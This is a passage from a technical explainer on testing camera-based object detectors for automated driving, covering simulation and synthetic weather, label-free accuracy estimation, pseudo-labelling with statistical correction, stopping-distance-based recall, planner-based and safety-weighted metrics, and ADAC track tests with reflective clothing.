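A simulator can produce any scene with perfect labels, including scenes too dangerous to film, such as a child running out from behind a van. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as any difference between a simulated observation and its real counterpart. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports that practitioners worry about materials, reflections and sensor behaviour. A simulator good enough for testing the planner may still be unsuitable for testing a detector, because the planner needs only positions and speeds.

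One way to narrow the gap is to start from real footage. *GSRAIN* (2026) rebuilds a recorded street in three dimensions and adds rain of a chosen intensity, up to 13 millimetres per hour. It first compares the detector's output on the rebuilt street with its output on the original footage, and the difference is small for vehicles. Any simulated test should include this check, because a low score could otherwise come from the rendering.

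In one scene, the smallest YOLO26 recognised a truck with a confidence of 0.63. As the rain grew heavier, the confidence fell to 0.41, and at 8.5 millimetres per hour the detector called the truck a car. With an operating point of 0.5, a vehicle detected at 0.41 gets no box. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) reports less sensitivity, with an unmodified Faster R-CNN still scoring 60.9 mAP at 100 millimetres per hour and 55.4 at 200. The two results are compatible, because mAP hardly changes if rain lowers every confidence by a similar amount. Simulated tests should therefore report recall at the operating point.

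Generative models can change the weather in recorded video or make a simulator's output look photographic. *RealWeather* (2026) turns clear footage into fog, rain or snow while preserving the main scene. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) passes video from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, through a model that adds realistic textures, wet reflections and street lighting. If the model moves or erases a pedestrian, that pedestrian's original bounding box becomes wrong, so someone should check a sample of the altered frames.

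Realistic generated pictures can still make a poor test. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures from 13 generative models. A classifier trained on pictures from Qwen, one of the newest, correctly classified 97.9 percent of new Qwen pictures but only 9.9 percent of real photos. The paper suggests that generated objects are easier to tell apart than real ones. A COCO-trained detector hasn't learned patterns specific to a generator's pictures, so it wouldn't gain in the same way, but tidy and typical pedestrians could still make its test too easy.

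Synthetic images seem more reliable for ranking detectors than for measuring how well they perform. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared four models at finding road debris in drone images. All four scored lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones, but they ranked in the same order. In 10,000 random draws of 76 of the 200 synthetic images, the best model always came first, and the full order stayed the same in 71 percent of draws. Four models would rank in the same order by chance one time in 24, so this is modest evidence. The models' mistakes also differed between real and synthetic images, so a synthetic test may lead developers to work on the wrong weakness.

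### Box stability

Another group of methods uses the new footage itself and looks for signs of trouble in the detector's output. Yang and colleagues, whose measured scores appeared earlier, found that a detector's boxes tend to stay in place on images it handles well, and to shift on images it handles badly, when somebody interferes with the network. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the detector normally and store its boxes.
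2. Run it again with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. For the COCO-trained RetinaNet, they dropped 15 percent of the values at two points in the backbone.
3. Pair the boxes from the two runs so that the total overlap is as large as possible.
4. Average the overlap of the pairs in each image, then average over all images.
5. Convert the result to an estimated mAP with a straight line fitted to labelled datasets.

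If an image has N pairs, b is a box from the first run and b′ is its partner, then:

Stability of an image = (1/N) × sum of IoU(b, b′)

Estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × mean stability

The paper describes the score as an average IoU, but its formula uses GIoU, a variant that also accounts for the distance between boxes that don't overlap.

N is the number of boxes in the run that produced fewer, so unmatched boxes don't count. If the normal run finds four pedestrians, and dropout removes two of them and moves the other two boxes only slightly, with an IoU of 0.9, the stability is still 0.9.

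Fitting the line requires labels, but not from the new footage. For vehicles, Yang and colleagues took ten labelled datasets and made 50 altered versions of each by randomly adjusting brightness, sharpness, rotation and the like. They fitted the line to the versions of nine datasets and estimated the score on the tenth, repeating this with each dataset left out in turn.

Estimates based on stability had an average error of 2.25 mAP points for vehicles and 3.29 for pedestrians. The best of the older methods, which rely on the detector's confidence or on image statistics, had errors of 4.46 and 3.42, so stability was only slightly more accurate for pedestrians.

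An even simpler method is to predict that the detector will match its mean score on the other labelled datasets. With the true scores in the paper, this guess has an average error of 5.0 points for vehicles and 5.8 for pedestrians. Box stability roughly halves both errors, which is a real gain but a smaller one than its error of two or three points may suggest.

Two of the three largest errors in the pedestrian estimates were on the road datasets with the lowest true scores. On CityPersons, the estimate was 6.26 points off a true score of 11.8, and on KITTI it was 5.16 points off 13.3. Yang and colleagues state that the method works when a detector is reasonably good, for example above 15 mAP. Both true scores are below that. A team can't check this condition without labels, because it depends on the score they are trying to estimate.

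That pedestrian detector had been trained on CrowdHuman. A separate test, which used COCO-trained detectors and two classes, gave an average error of 4.29 points. On KITTI, the estimate for people was off by 4.6 points from a true value of 11.9, and the estimate for cars was off by 12.5 points from a true value of 43.7. The error for cars is nearly as large as the transfer loss calculated earlier for BDD100K.

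### Prediction Consistency and Reliability

In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) get their evidence from a single run. Before NMS removes duplicates, a detector typically has many raw boxes around each spot, and these contain information that the final output lacks. Their method, PCR, calculates two scores from these raw boxes.

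The consistency score covers final boxes with low confidence. For each one, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the raw boxes overlapping it, and compares the two:

Closeness = 1 − (distance between the centres / half the diagonal of the final box)

Consistency of a box = (IoU + closeness) / 2

Suppose the final box is 100 by 100 pixels and the rectangle extends 25 pixels further to the right. The IoU is 0.80, the centres are 12.5 pixels apart, the closeness is 0.82 and the consistency is 0.81. The program multiplies the consistency by a weight that is close to 1 for low-confidence boxes and close to 0 for the rest, then averages the results over the image.

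High consistency here is a bad sign. It means the detector has drawn many low-confidence boxes in the same place and no high-confidence one, which often happens where there is no object.

The reliability score covers final boxes with high confidence:

Reliability = weight of the raw boxes around confident final boxes / weight of all raw boxes

Confident raw boxes have a weight near 1 and doubtful ones a small fixed weight. High reliability is a good sign, because many raw boxes agree that an object is there. A fitted equation then combines the two:

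Estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × mean consistency + w₂ × mean reliability

The paper's main text and supplement give different values for the method's constants. For example, the boundary between low and high confidence is 0.5 in the main text and 0.4 in the supplement.

Yoo and colleagues compared PCR with their own rerun of box stability. They fitted both methods twice, once to Yang and colleagues' altered images and once to images with ten kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. The estimates themselves were always for real, unaltered datasets. The table gives the average error in mAP points, and the last column gives the error from guessing the mean of the other datasets' true scores:

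| Objects and detector | Stability, fitted to altered images | PCR, fitted to altered images | Stability, fitted to damaged images | PCR, fitted to damaged images | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 13.50 | 6.57 | 4.9 |
| Vehicles, RetinaNet, Swin-T | 7.69 | 3.82 | 5.18 | 4.26 | 6.0 |
| Vehicles, Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.33 | 3.98 | 10.32 | 7.23 | 4.9 |
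| Vehicles, Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 5.57 | 3.36 | 6.85 | 4.70 | 5.1 |
| Pedestrians, RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.77 | 2.88 | 10.23 | 2.96 | 6.5 |
| Pedestrians, RetinaNet, Swin-T | 3.17 | 2.71 | 6.08 | 3.65 | 4.8 |
| Pedestrians, Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 5.88 | 3.39 | 10.09 | 5.54 | 6.7 |
| Pedestrians, Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 3.57 | 2.57 | 6.98 | 4.88 | 6.0 |

PCR has the lower error in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Its average error over all eight columns of results in the paper is 4.61 points for vehicles and 3.57 for pedestrians, though the paper's text gives 5.03 and 3.60. PCR also beats the guess in every row when it is fitted to altered images.

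Fitting to damaged images made nearly every estimate worse, although it was supposed to be more realistic. With this fitting, box stability did worse than the guess in seven of eight rows, and PCR did in two. Scores on the damaged images range from almost 0 to 40, and one straight line fits that range badly. Yoo and colleagues found that leaving out image sets with scores below 5 lowered PCR's average error for vehicles from 5.69 to 5.16.

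They also tested PCR on the hardest tenth of the images in each dataset. Its estimates were off by 13.1 points on average with one line fitted to the whole range of scores, and by 5.6 with a line fitted only to low scores. A team could know to use the low-score line only if it already knew that the detector was failing.

PCR's advantage over box stability also nearly disappeared when COCO-trained detectors had to find several classes. The average error was 7.75 points for PCR and 7.96 for stability. This test is the closest to running a pretrained detector on the road, and errors of that size would hide most of the differences between detectors that a team might want to measure.

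PCR also depends on the boxes that NMS discards, so it can't be used without modification on RT-DETR or other detectors that don't use NMS.

### Objects that leave no trace

Suppose a detector draws five confident, stable boxes in each of two frames. The first frame contains five pedestrians, and the second contains the same five and five more in deep shadow, where the network responds exactly as it does to an empty street. Recall is 100 percent in the first frame and 50 percent in the second, but any score calculated from the detector's output alone is the same for both.

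Box stability and PCR can work despite this because the conditions that cause misses usually also affect the objects the detector does find. A dark street that hides some pedestrians also makes the boxes around others wobble, and the fitted line converts the average wobble into an average score. The estimate goes wrong when wobble and misses don't rise together as usual, for example if most people are in good light and a few are almost invisible.

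PCR can detect weaker signs of an object than box stability can, because it uses raw boxes with low confidence. But in the threshold tests by Taylor and colleagues described earlier, some objects had no matching box even with the confidence threshold near zero.

Comparing several versions of the same image doesn't solve the problem either. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) alter each image in several ways and measure how well a detector's boxes agree across the versions. Their comparisons of detectors on Open Images and KITTI agreed with label-based measures more than 90 percent of the time. But if a detector misses the same pedestrian in every version, its boxes still agree, and comparing it with another detector that also misses the pedestrian can't reveal the error.

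These methods also estimate mAP across all confidence thresholds, while a vehicle depends on recall at one threshold. They seem best suited to monitoring a fleet for sudden changes, where new estimates can be compared with earlier ones from the same detector and cameras.

### A larger model as annotator

A second model can find objects that the first one misses completely. A team could run a large text-prompted detector over the footage overnight, treat its boxes as labels and score the small detector being tested against them. The large detector can be far too slow for use in a vehicle, because it doesn't have to process the footage live.

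The quality of such labels depends on the footage. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) used Grounding DINO and a small share of human labels to annotate four datasets, then trained ordinary detectors on them. On COCO and PASCAL VOC, these detectors did about as well as ones trained on human labels. They did worse on the two road datasets, Cityscapes and especially KITTI. KITTI's unusual labelling rules probably explain part of its result, but the ranking is discouraging for road tests. Adding more models to Grounding DINO didn't find more of the objects in COCO and produced more false detections.

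More seriously, both models tend to miss the same people. Suppose a road test contains 1,000 pedestrians. The annotator finds 800 of them, and the small detector finds 600, of which 570 are among the annotator's 800. The small detector's recall is 570 / 800, or 71 percent, when measured against the annotator's labels, but its true recall is 600 / 1,000, or 60 percent.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tried to make better stand-in labels by blending the two models' answers, giving more weight to whichever was more confident. They tested this on image classification, which involves no boxes. With CLIP as the outside model, the estimated error rate was off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best method that used only the classifier's own output. With SigLIP instead, it was off by 7.32,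 so adding an outside model doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

### Correcting the annotator with a small labelled sample

People can measure the annotator's bias on a few frames and subtract it everywhere else. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. The general form is:

Corrected mean = model's mean on all the footage + (people's mean − model's mean) on the labelled sample

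Recall is a ratio, so a team can correct its two halves separately. The first is the number of pedestrians per frame, and the second is the number of those that the detector finds. In this invented example, the team takes one frame from each of 1,000 clips for the model to annotate. It draws another 50 frames at random from the same drives, and both the model and people annotate those:

| Labels | Pedestrians per frame | Of those, found by the detector |
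|---|---|---|
| Model, 1,000 frames | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Model, 50 frames | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| People, 50 frames | 10.0 | 6.4 |

Pedestrians per frame = 8.0 + (10.0 − 7.8) = 10.2

Found per frame = 6.0 + (6.4 − 5.9) = 6.5

Recall = 6.5 / 10.2 = 64 percent

The model's labels alone would have given 6.0 / 8.0, or 75 percent. The correction is large because the model missed about a fifth of the pedestrians, and the detector missed most of those too.

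The people's 50 frames give almost the same recall by themselves, 6.4 / 10.0, but with a wider margin of error. To calculate the margins, the team works out one number for each frame:

e = pedestrians found − (recall × pedestrians present)

If e has a standard deviation of 2.0 with people's labels, the margin from 50 frames is

1.96 × (2.0 / √50) / 10.0 = 0.055

or 5.5 points. For the corrected estimate, suppose e has a standard deviation of 1.8 with the model's labels, and the difference between the two versions of e has a standard deviation of 1.0:

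1.96 × √(1.0² / 50 + 1.8² / 1,000) / 10.2 = 0.029

The margin falls to 2.9 points. With people's labels alone, the team would need roughly 175 frames to match it.

The saving depends on how much the difference between the model's numbers and the people's labels varies from frame to frame. If that difference had a standard deviation of 2.5, the margin would be 6.9 points, which is worse than the margin without the model. A team can avoid this by multiplying the model's numbers by a weight between 0 and 1 before correcting them, and choosing the weight that gives the smallest margin. A weight of 0 leaves only the people's labels.

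The correction removes a constant bias, but it fails if the labelled frames aren't a random sample. If people label only daytime frames, they never see the pedestrians the model misses at night. As in any road test, they should also label without seeing the model's boxes. Labelling 50 frames can correct the estimate of overall recall but not of recall for cyclists at night, because very few of those frames will show a cyclist at night.

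### Flagging unfamiliar images

The last kind of method uses only the images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) passes each camera frame through a large pretrained network, which condenses it into a list of several hundred numbers. It then fits a statistical model to the numbers from the training images and flags a new frame as unfamiliar if its numbers would be very unlikely under that model.

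The monitor's threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, and the monitor was then scored on how many unfamiliar ones it let through. The best version used Grounding DINO's image network. It flagged every image from Indian roads, every one with artificial raindrops on the lens and every one in the heaviest artificial fog, but only 64 percent of those in light artificial fog. It flagged 65 percent of images in real rain, so artificial rain was again a poor guide to real rain, this time because it was too easy to detect.

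The monitor's flags don't show how much accuracy a detector loses. The table sets them beside Grounding DINO's detection scores on ACDC, from the earlier section on text-prompted detectors:

| ACDC condition | Images flagged | Grounding DINO's score |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 98% | 27.9 |
| Snow | 96% | 51.1 |
| Fog | 92% | 56.2 |
| Rain | 65% | 37.3 |

The monitor flags nearly all images in both fog and darkness, but the detector scores twice as high in fog as in darkness. The monitor flags rain images least often, although the detector's score in rain is the second lowest. This comparison is rough because the scores also depend on which objects appear in each condition, but a team that used the share of flagged images to measure risk would rank these conditions badly.

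How unfamiliar an image is to a network gives some indication of how well the network will perform on it. Keser and colleagues took a network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel, ran it on the Indian images, and discarded the most unfamiliar ones. The network scored 43.6 on all the images, 46.9 on the most familiar half and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter, so discarding three quarters of the images raised the score by less than 6 points.

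In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain why it is hard to estimate how much a detected shift in the data has reduced a model's performance. The same change in the data can have different causes, and each calls for a different calculation. They used customer records rather than images. When the mix of customers changed, reweighting old labelled data predicted the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to within 0.01. When a software fault had corrupted the records, the same calculation was off by 0.16, while assuming that nothing had changed was off by only 0.09.

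A vehicle fleet has both kinds of change. If the vehicles start to drive more at night, a team can reweight its old test results to give night images more weight. Reweighting won't help if a camera has a smeared lens, because the old results include no comparable images. A monitor may flag both changes in the same way, so someone has to look at the images to tell which it is.

Flags can help the team decide which footage people should label first, since the team will probably learn more from a few hundred frames of an unfamiliar district than from the same number of a familiar one. The team should keep those frames out of the random sample it uses to correct a model's labels. A sample full of unusual frames would make the annotating model look worse than it is on ordinary roads, so the corrected recall would be wrong.

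## Which detection errors matter for driving?

At 50 km/h, a car needs about 28 metres to stop. A detector that first reports a pedestrian at 20 metres is too late, even if it finds that person in every later frame. mAP does not weight errors by distance or danger, so a detector that misses children just ahead can score as well as one that misses distant parked cars.

Researchers have proposed scores that give more weight to dangerous errors, but little evidence shows how much these scores change the ranking of real detectors. Track tests of complete cars measure more directly whether a car responds safely. In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC reported that nearly all of the six cars it tested failed to brake properly for a child dummy with reflective clothing and a school bag, although all six had detected the dummy when it wore dark clothing.

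### Equal scores, unequal danger

In a road test with 500 labelled cars and 500 labelled people, missing a parked car 80 metres away lowers recall for cars by 0.2 percentage points, and missing a child 15 metres ahead lowers recall for people by the same amount. Two detectors that each make one of these errors, with otherwise identical results, can therefore have the same mAP. If the test had fewer labelled people than cars, missing the child would lower mAP more, but only because of the difference in label counts.

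mAP also barely reflects how much a false box would affect driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) gives the example of a detector that always reports a nonexistent vehicle directly in front of the car. Its mAP is roughly the same as if the false vehicle were 30 metres behind, where it would hardly affect the driving.

mAP can also penalise errors that make almost no difference. If a detector calls a delivery van ahead a truck and the label says "car", the scoring program counts a missed car and a false truck. The vehicle should brake for either.

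### Stopping distance and required detection distance

A vehicle keeps moving at full speed during the reaction time, then slows down:

Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

With speed in metres per second, a reaction time of one second and hard braking at 7 m/s², the distance at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is:

13.9 × 1 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 27.7 metres

The last column of this table assumes weaker braking of 4 m/s², as on a slippery road:

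| Speed | Reaction | Braking at 7 m/s² | Stopping distance | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 5.0 m | 13.3 m | 17.0 m |
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 13.8 m | 27.7 m | 38.0 m |
| 80 km/h | 22.2 m | 35.3 m | 57.5 m | 84.0 m |

*Sichtbarkeit von Personen bei Dunkelheit*, a graphic from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives nearly the same figures, 14 metres at 30 km/h and 28 metres at 50 km/h.

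In a vehicle that brakes by itself, the one second has to cover everything from when a pedestrian comes within range to when the brakes take effect, including missed frames, tracking and computation. The required detection distance is then the stopping distance plus a small safety margin. A system that only warns the driver needs a longer detection distance. If the warning takes 0.42 seconds, as in the earlier example, and the driver takes another second to react, the stopping distance at 50 km/h rises from 27.7 to 33.5 metres.

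The required distance can settle practical choices such as the input size. If the example camera's frames are shrunk to half their width, recall for an adult falls to 50 percent at about 58 metres, according to the earlier rough estimate from drone images. That is the stopping distance at 80 km/h. At the 13.3 metres needed at 30 km/h, the same adult is 64 pixels tall in the smaller frame. Halving the frame width might be acceptable for a shuttle that never exceeds 30 km/h, but not for a car on a country road.

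### Recall inside the required distance

Once a team knows the required distance, it can calculate recall for the road users within it. In this invented test, two detectors each find 700 of 1,000 pedestrians:

| Pedestrians | Labelled | Found by detector A | Found by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 28 metres | 300 | 285 | 225 |
| Beyond 28 metres | 700 | 415 | 475 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

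Detectors A and B both have an overall recall of 70 percent. Within 28 metres, A's recall is 95 percent and B's is 75 percent, so B misses five times as many of the pedestrians who matter most at 50 km/h. At 80 km/h, some of the pedestrians beyond 28 metres matter too, which could change the comparison.

Counting frames inside the range can still hide late detections. If a car approaches a pedestrian at a steady speed and the detector first reports them at 20 metres, it finds them in 20/28, or 71 percent, of the frames within 28 metres, but too late for the car to stop. A better measure is the share of people the detector reports by the time they are 28 metres away.

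That measure doesn't work for people who first become visible at a shorter distance. If a child runs out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h will hit the child even with a very fast detector, but how fast it is affects the impact:

Impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × braking rate × distance left for braking

If the total delay is one second, the car has 1.1 metres left to brake and hits the child at 48 km/h. If the delay is 0.4 seconds, the car has 9.4 metres left and hits the child at 28 km/h. For these encounters, the team should report the delay after the person first becomes visible.

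It also needs a limit on how far to the side a person can be and still count. A car at 50 km/h takes about three seconds to stop under the same assumptions, and a child running at 3 m/s covers 9 metres in that time. Counting only people already in the lane would leave out many of the children the detector needs to find.

### Comparing the planner's decisions

Distance is only a rough guide to danger, because a pedestrian 20 metres away may be behind a fence. Philion and colleagues instead measure how much a detector's errors change what a planner would do. A planner here is a neural network that receives a map and the positions of nearby objects over the last two seconds. Their method works as follows:

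1. Give the planner the true objects. For each of a series of moments over the next four seconds or so, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each square of a grid, with squares 0.3 metres wide.
2. Give the same planner the objects that the detector reported.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities and add up the differences over all the moments.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

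Difference = sum over all squares of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a square given the true objects, and q is its probability given the detected objects. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

A simplified planner with only two options, to stop or to continue, shows how the formula treats different errors:

| Error | Chance of stopping, true objects | Chance of stopping, detected objects | Difference |
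|---|---|---|---|
| Missed child ahead | 90% | 10% | 1.76 |
| Missed parked car 80 metres away | 10% | 9% | 0.0006 |
| False child ahead | 10% | 90% | 1.76 |

The formula penalizes missing the child about 3,000 times as heavily as missing the parked car. But detecting a child who isn't there gets exactly the same penalty as missing a real one, because the formula measures how much the plan changes rather than how much harm follows. Braking for nothing can cause a rear-end collision, but most people would consider hitting a child far worse. A team that uses this score should therefore report missed objects and false boxes separately.

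Philion and colleagues trained their planner on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. On other recorded drives, its most probable predicted position was on average 1.27 metres from the car's actual position. They treat the planner as good enough to judge detections, but not to drive a car.

### Do planner-based scores rank detectors differently?

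Philion and colleagues compared their planner-based score with the standard nuScenes score, which is half mAP and half a measure of errors in properties such as position and orientation. They deleted five vehicles at a time from the true labels, choosing them by distance or by speed. The standard score stayed roughly the same whichever vehicles they deleted, but the planner-based score got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast.

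With random errors added instead, such as missed objects anywhere in the scene or slightly shifted boxes, the two scores rose and fell together. A planner-based score should therefore change the ranking of detectors mainly when they differ in which objects they miss, not just in how many.

They also showed people pairs of short animations of the same scene with different artificial errors, and asked which errors were more dangerous. People agreed with the planner-based score in 79 percent of 730 responses. This is a fairly weak test of safety. The researchers used just 75 scenes and chose only pairs on which the two scores disagreed, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. Agreement with ordinary people's intuition also doesn't show that the score predicts collisions.

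The only real detector tested was MEGVII, which uses lidar. According to the planner-based score, its worst error was a false object directly ahead, which made a truck seem to move backwards and led the planner to predict that the car would stop. In the scene where MEGVII scored best, the car was waiting at a traffic light, and the detector reported several people who weren't there, but these false detections didn't affect the plan. Because the results cover only one detector, they can't show whether the score would rank several detectors differently from mAP.

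In the study described earlier, Pham Cong and colleagues used the share of braking decisions that stayed unchanged. This measure is also planner-based and is easier to explain than a divergence, but it does not count errors that nearly changed the decision.

### From boxes in the image to positions on the road

Philion and colleagues' planner needs positions on the road seen from above, which a detector with two-dimensional boxes doesn't supply. On a flat road, a team can estimate distance from the lower edge of the box:

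Distance = focal length in pixels × camera height / pixels below the horizon

With the example camera, 1.5 metres above the road, a pedestrian's feet at 50 metres are 30 pixels below the horizon. If the detector draws the bottom edge of the box 3 pixels too high, the estimated distance is 55.6 metres. At 15 metres, the same error adds only half a metre.

Loose boxes can therefore matter more than the earlier comparison of missed objects and box accuracy suggested. If the lower edge of a box is a few pixels too high, the person seems further away than they are. The same error in the upper edge does no harm here, but IoU treats the two alike. The planner-based score would also include errors in the conversion, for example on hills, so the detector wouldn't necessarily be the cause of a poor result.

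### Weighting objects by their danger

Other researchers assign each object a weight without running a planner. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes a model that gives every object three scores between 0 and 1: one for how close it is, one for whether its path would cross the vehicle's, and one for how soon they would collide. The object's criticality is a weighted sum of the three scores.

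The weights then replace simple counts. In its basic form, safety-weighted recall is:

Safety-weighted recall = total criticality of the objects found / total criticality of all objects

Suppose the three scores count equally. A child 15 metres ahead in the vehicle's path might score 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, for a criticality of 0.9. A parked car 80 metres away, outside the path, might score 0.2, 0 and 0.1, for a criticality of 0.1. A detector that finds only one of the two has an ordinary recall of 50 percent, but its safety-weighted recall is 90 percent if it finds the child and 10 percent if it finds the car.

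A matching form of precision weights the detector's boxes, so that a false obstacle in the vehicle's path lowers precision more than one beside the road. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) combines the two into a single score, Critical Average Precision, applies it to nine detectors on nuScenes, and argues that the results call into question the usual way of rating and choosing detectors for driving. This comparison is more relevant to rankings than Philion and colleagues' test of one detector, but all nine detect objects in 3D, so the result may not carry over to COCO-trained detectors.

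The weights can also be dangerously low. A child standing still on the pavement isn't on a collision course, so two of the three scores may be close to zero, but the child may run into the road a second later. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to improve such weights with a dataset whose labels account for how objects move, and a model that predicts how critical each object is. A team without such a model can set a minimum weight for every pedestrian and cyclist near the road.

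### Whose planner, and whose weights?

The main objection to planner-based scores is that the same detector can score differently with a different planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes such a score, acknowledges this. It recommends checking the planner thoroughly before using it for evaluation, and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner.

Because the score depends on the planner, it can hide serious errors. If a planner learned from drives in which pedestrians rarely stepped into the road, it may barely react to them. A detector that missed every pedestrian would then get a good score, because the plan would be nearly the same without them. Philion and colleagues' planner learned only from the paths of vehicles in ordinary traffic, so anyone using it to test pedestrian detection should first check that it slows down when a pedestrian is in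 the way.

Scores that depend on the planner can be an advantage for a company building a complete vehicle, since its own planner will receive the detector's boxes. But the company has to repeat the evaluation whenever the planner changes, and its scores aren't useful to anyone with a different planner.

Safety-weighted scores don't need a planner, but they depend on the choice of weights. Doubling the weight for distance could change which detector ranks first. Recall within the required detection distance is cruder than planner-based or safety-weighted scores, but any reader can check its assumptions about speed, reaction time and braking. It is probably the best main measure for a team choosing a pretrained detector. If the team has a planner, it can add a planner-based score to find errors that distance alone misses.

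### Emergency braking for people in reflective clothing

All these scores predict how a vehicle might behave. A track test drives a complete car towards a dummy and records whether it stops. ADAC did this at night with six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, reports these results:

| Dummy | Clothing | Result |
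|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary high-visibility vest | All six cars braked in time |
| Adult | Standard reflective workwear | Nearly all reacted too late or not at all |
| Child | Dark | All six detected the dummy |
| Child | Reflective, with a school bag | Nearly all failed |

The Mercedes was the only car to detect a child in reflective clothing who ran into the road from behind a parked car, so such clothing doesn't prevent every system from detecting a pedestrian.

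The results within each car suggest that what the dummy wore or carried caused the difference in results. For the child dummy, the effect of the reflective clothing can't be separated from that of the school bag. Hesse warns against directly comparing results between cars. ADAC modelled the tests on the night-time tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, but chose a separate reference speed for each car, and a car with a lower reference speed needs less distance to stop.

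ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors, and believes updates could fix many of the problems. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) attributes the trouble to reflectors placed low on the body. That would explain why workwear, which often has reflective bands on the legs, caused problems when an ordinary vest did not. A classifier trained on few images of people with such bands might mistake the bands for part of a road sign or a marker post. This is a guess, since the tests measured only what the cars did.

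ADAC still advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing, because it makes them much easier for human drivers to see.

### What a track test shows about the detector

A track test shows whether the whole chain of sensors, software and brakes worked in one situation. When a car hits the dummy, the cause could be any of several faults:

- The detector drew no box around the dummy.
- It drew a box, but with too little confidence or the wrong class.
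- The camera and the radar disagreed, and the software ignored the detection.
- The detection was correct, but the system braked too late or decided not to brake.

Carmakers also have to avoid needless emergency stops, so a system may wait for stronger evidence before braking than a detector normally needs to report an object. A car could therefore hit a test dummy that its detector had found.

A good result is just as hard to attribute, because a car that stops for a cyclist in the dark may have detected the cyclist with its radar rather than its camera. Many production systems use radar, which measures distance directly and doesn't need daylight. *Radarsichtbarkeit von Zweirädern*, by the Swiss motoring club TCS, examines how reliably radar-based cruise control and emergency braking detect bicycles and motorcycles, and whether radar reflectors help.

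Carmakers also train detectors on their own footage, so ADAC's results don't show how a COCO-trained detector would handle reflective clothing, but they are a good reason to test it. COCO and BDD100K don't label reflective clothing, so testers would need to add labels to score it separately, and few teams would expect safety clothing to cause misses.

A team can test this without driving towards anyone by parking its vehicle on a closed road at night, with the headlights on, and filming a person walking towards it from 80 metres away. The person would repeat the walk in dark clothes, an ordinary vest and full reflective workwear. The team would then compare the distances at which the detector first detects the person, which would separate the detector's performance from that of the rest of the braking system. It should repeat the test with several people and backgrounds. Because a parked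 camera has less motion blur, the team should also drive some of the approaches on a track, with a dummy in place of the person.

Track tests also cover few situations, often with few repetitions. A car that stops in three out of three independent runs could still have a failure rate as high as 63 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence by the calculation behind the rule of three. Passing a standard test is therefore weak evidence about other conditions, and the prescribed scenarios don't yet include this kind of reflective clothing.

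### What the ISO standards require

Two international standards deal with this kind of failure, in which the vehicle misjudges the scene even though nothing is broken. Under ISO 21448, published in 2022, developers should look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as glare or unusual clothing. They should reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones through further analysis and testing. They also have to set criteria for acceptable risk and show that the vehicle meets them.

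ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, applies similar ideas to machine learning. Developers who follow it state what their training and test data must cover, check the data for gaps and errors, and keep the test data independent of the training data. It also covers monitoring after release.

Neither document sets a minimum mAP, recall or detection distance. A developer has to choose these figures and justify them for the intended use, and a COCO score doesn't provide that justification.

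Suppose a developer allows an emergency braking system at most one collision in 10,000 dangerous encounters, and assumes that the driver prevents 99 of every 100 collisions the system would fail to prevent. The system can then fail in one encounter in 100. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure to support that rate. The assumption about the driver also needs evidence, because a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard for both the driver and the camera to see. If the driver prevented only 90 of every 100 such collisions, the permitted failure rate would fall to one in 1,000, and the test would need about 3,000 encounters.
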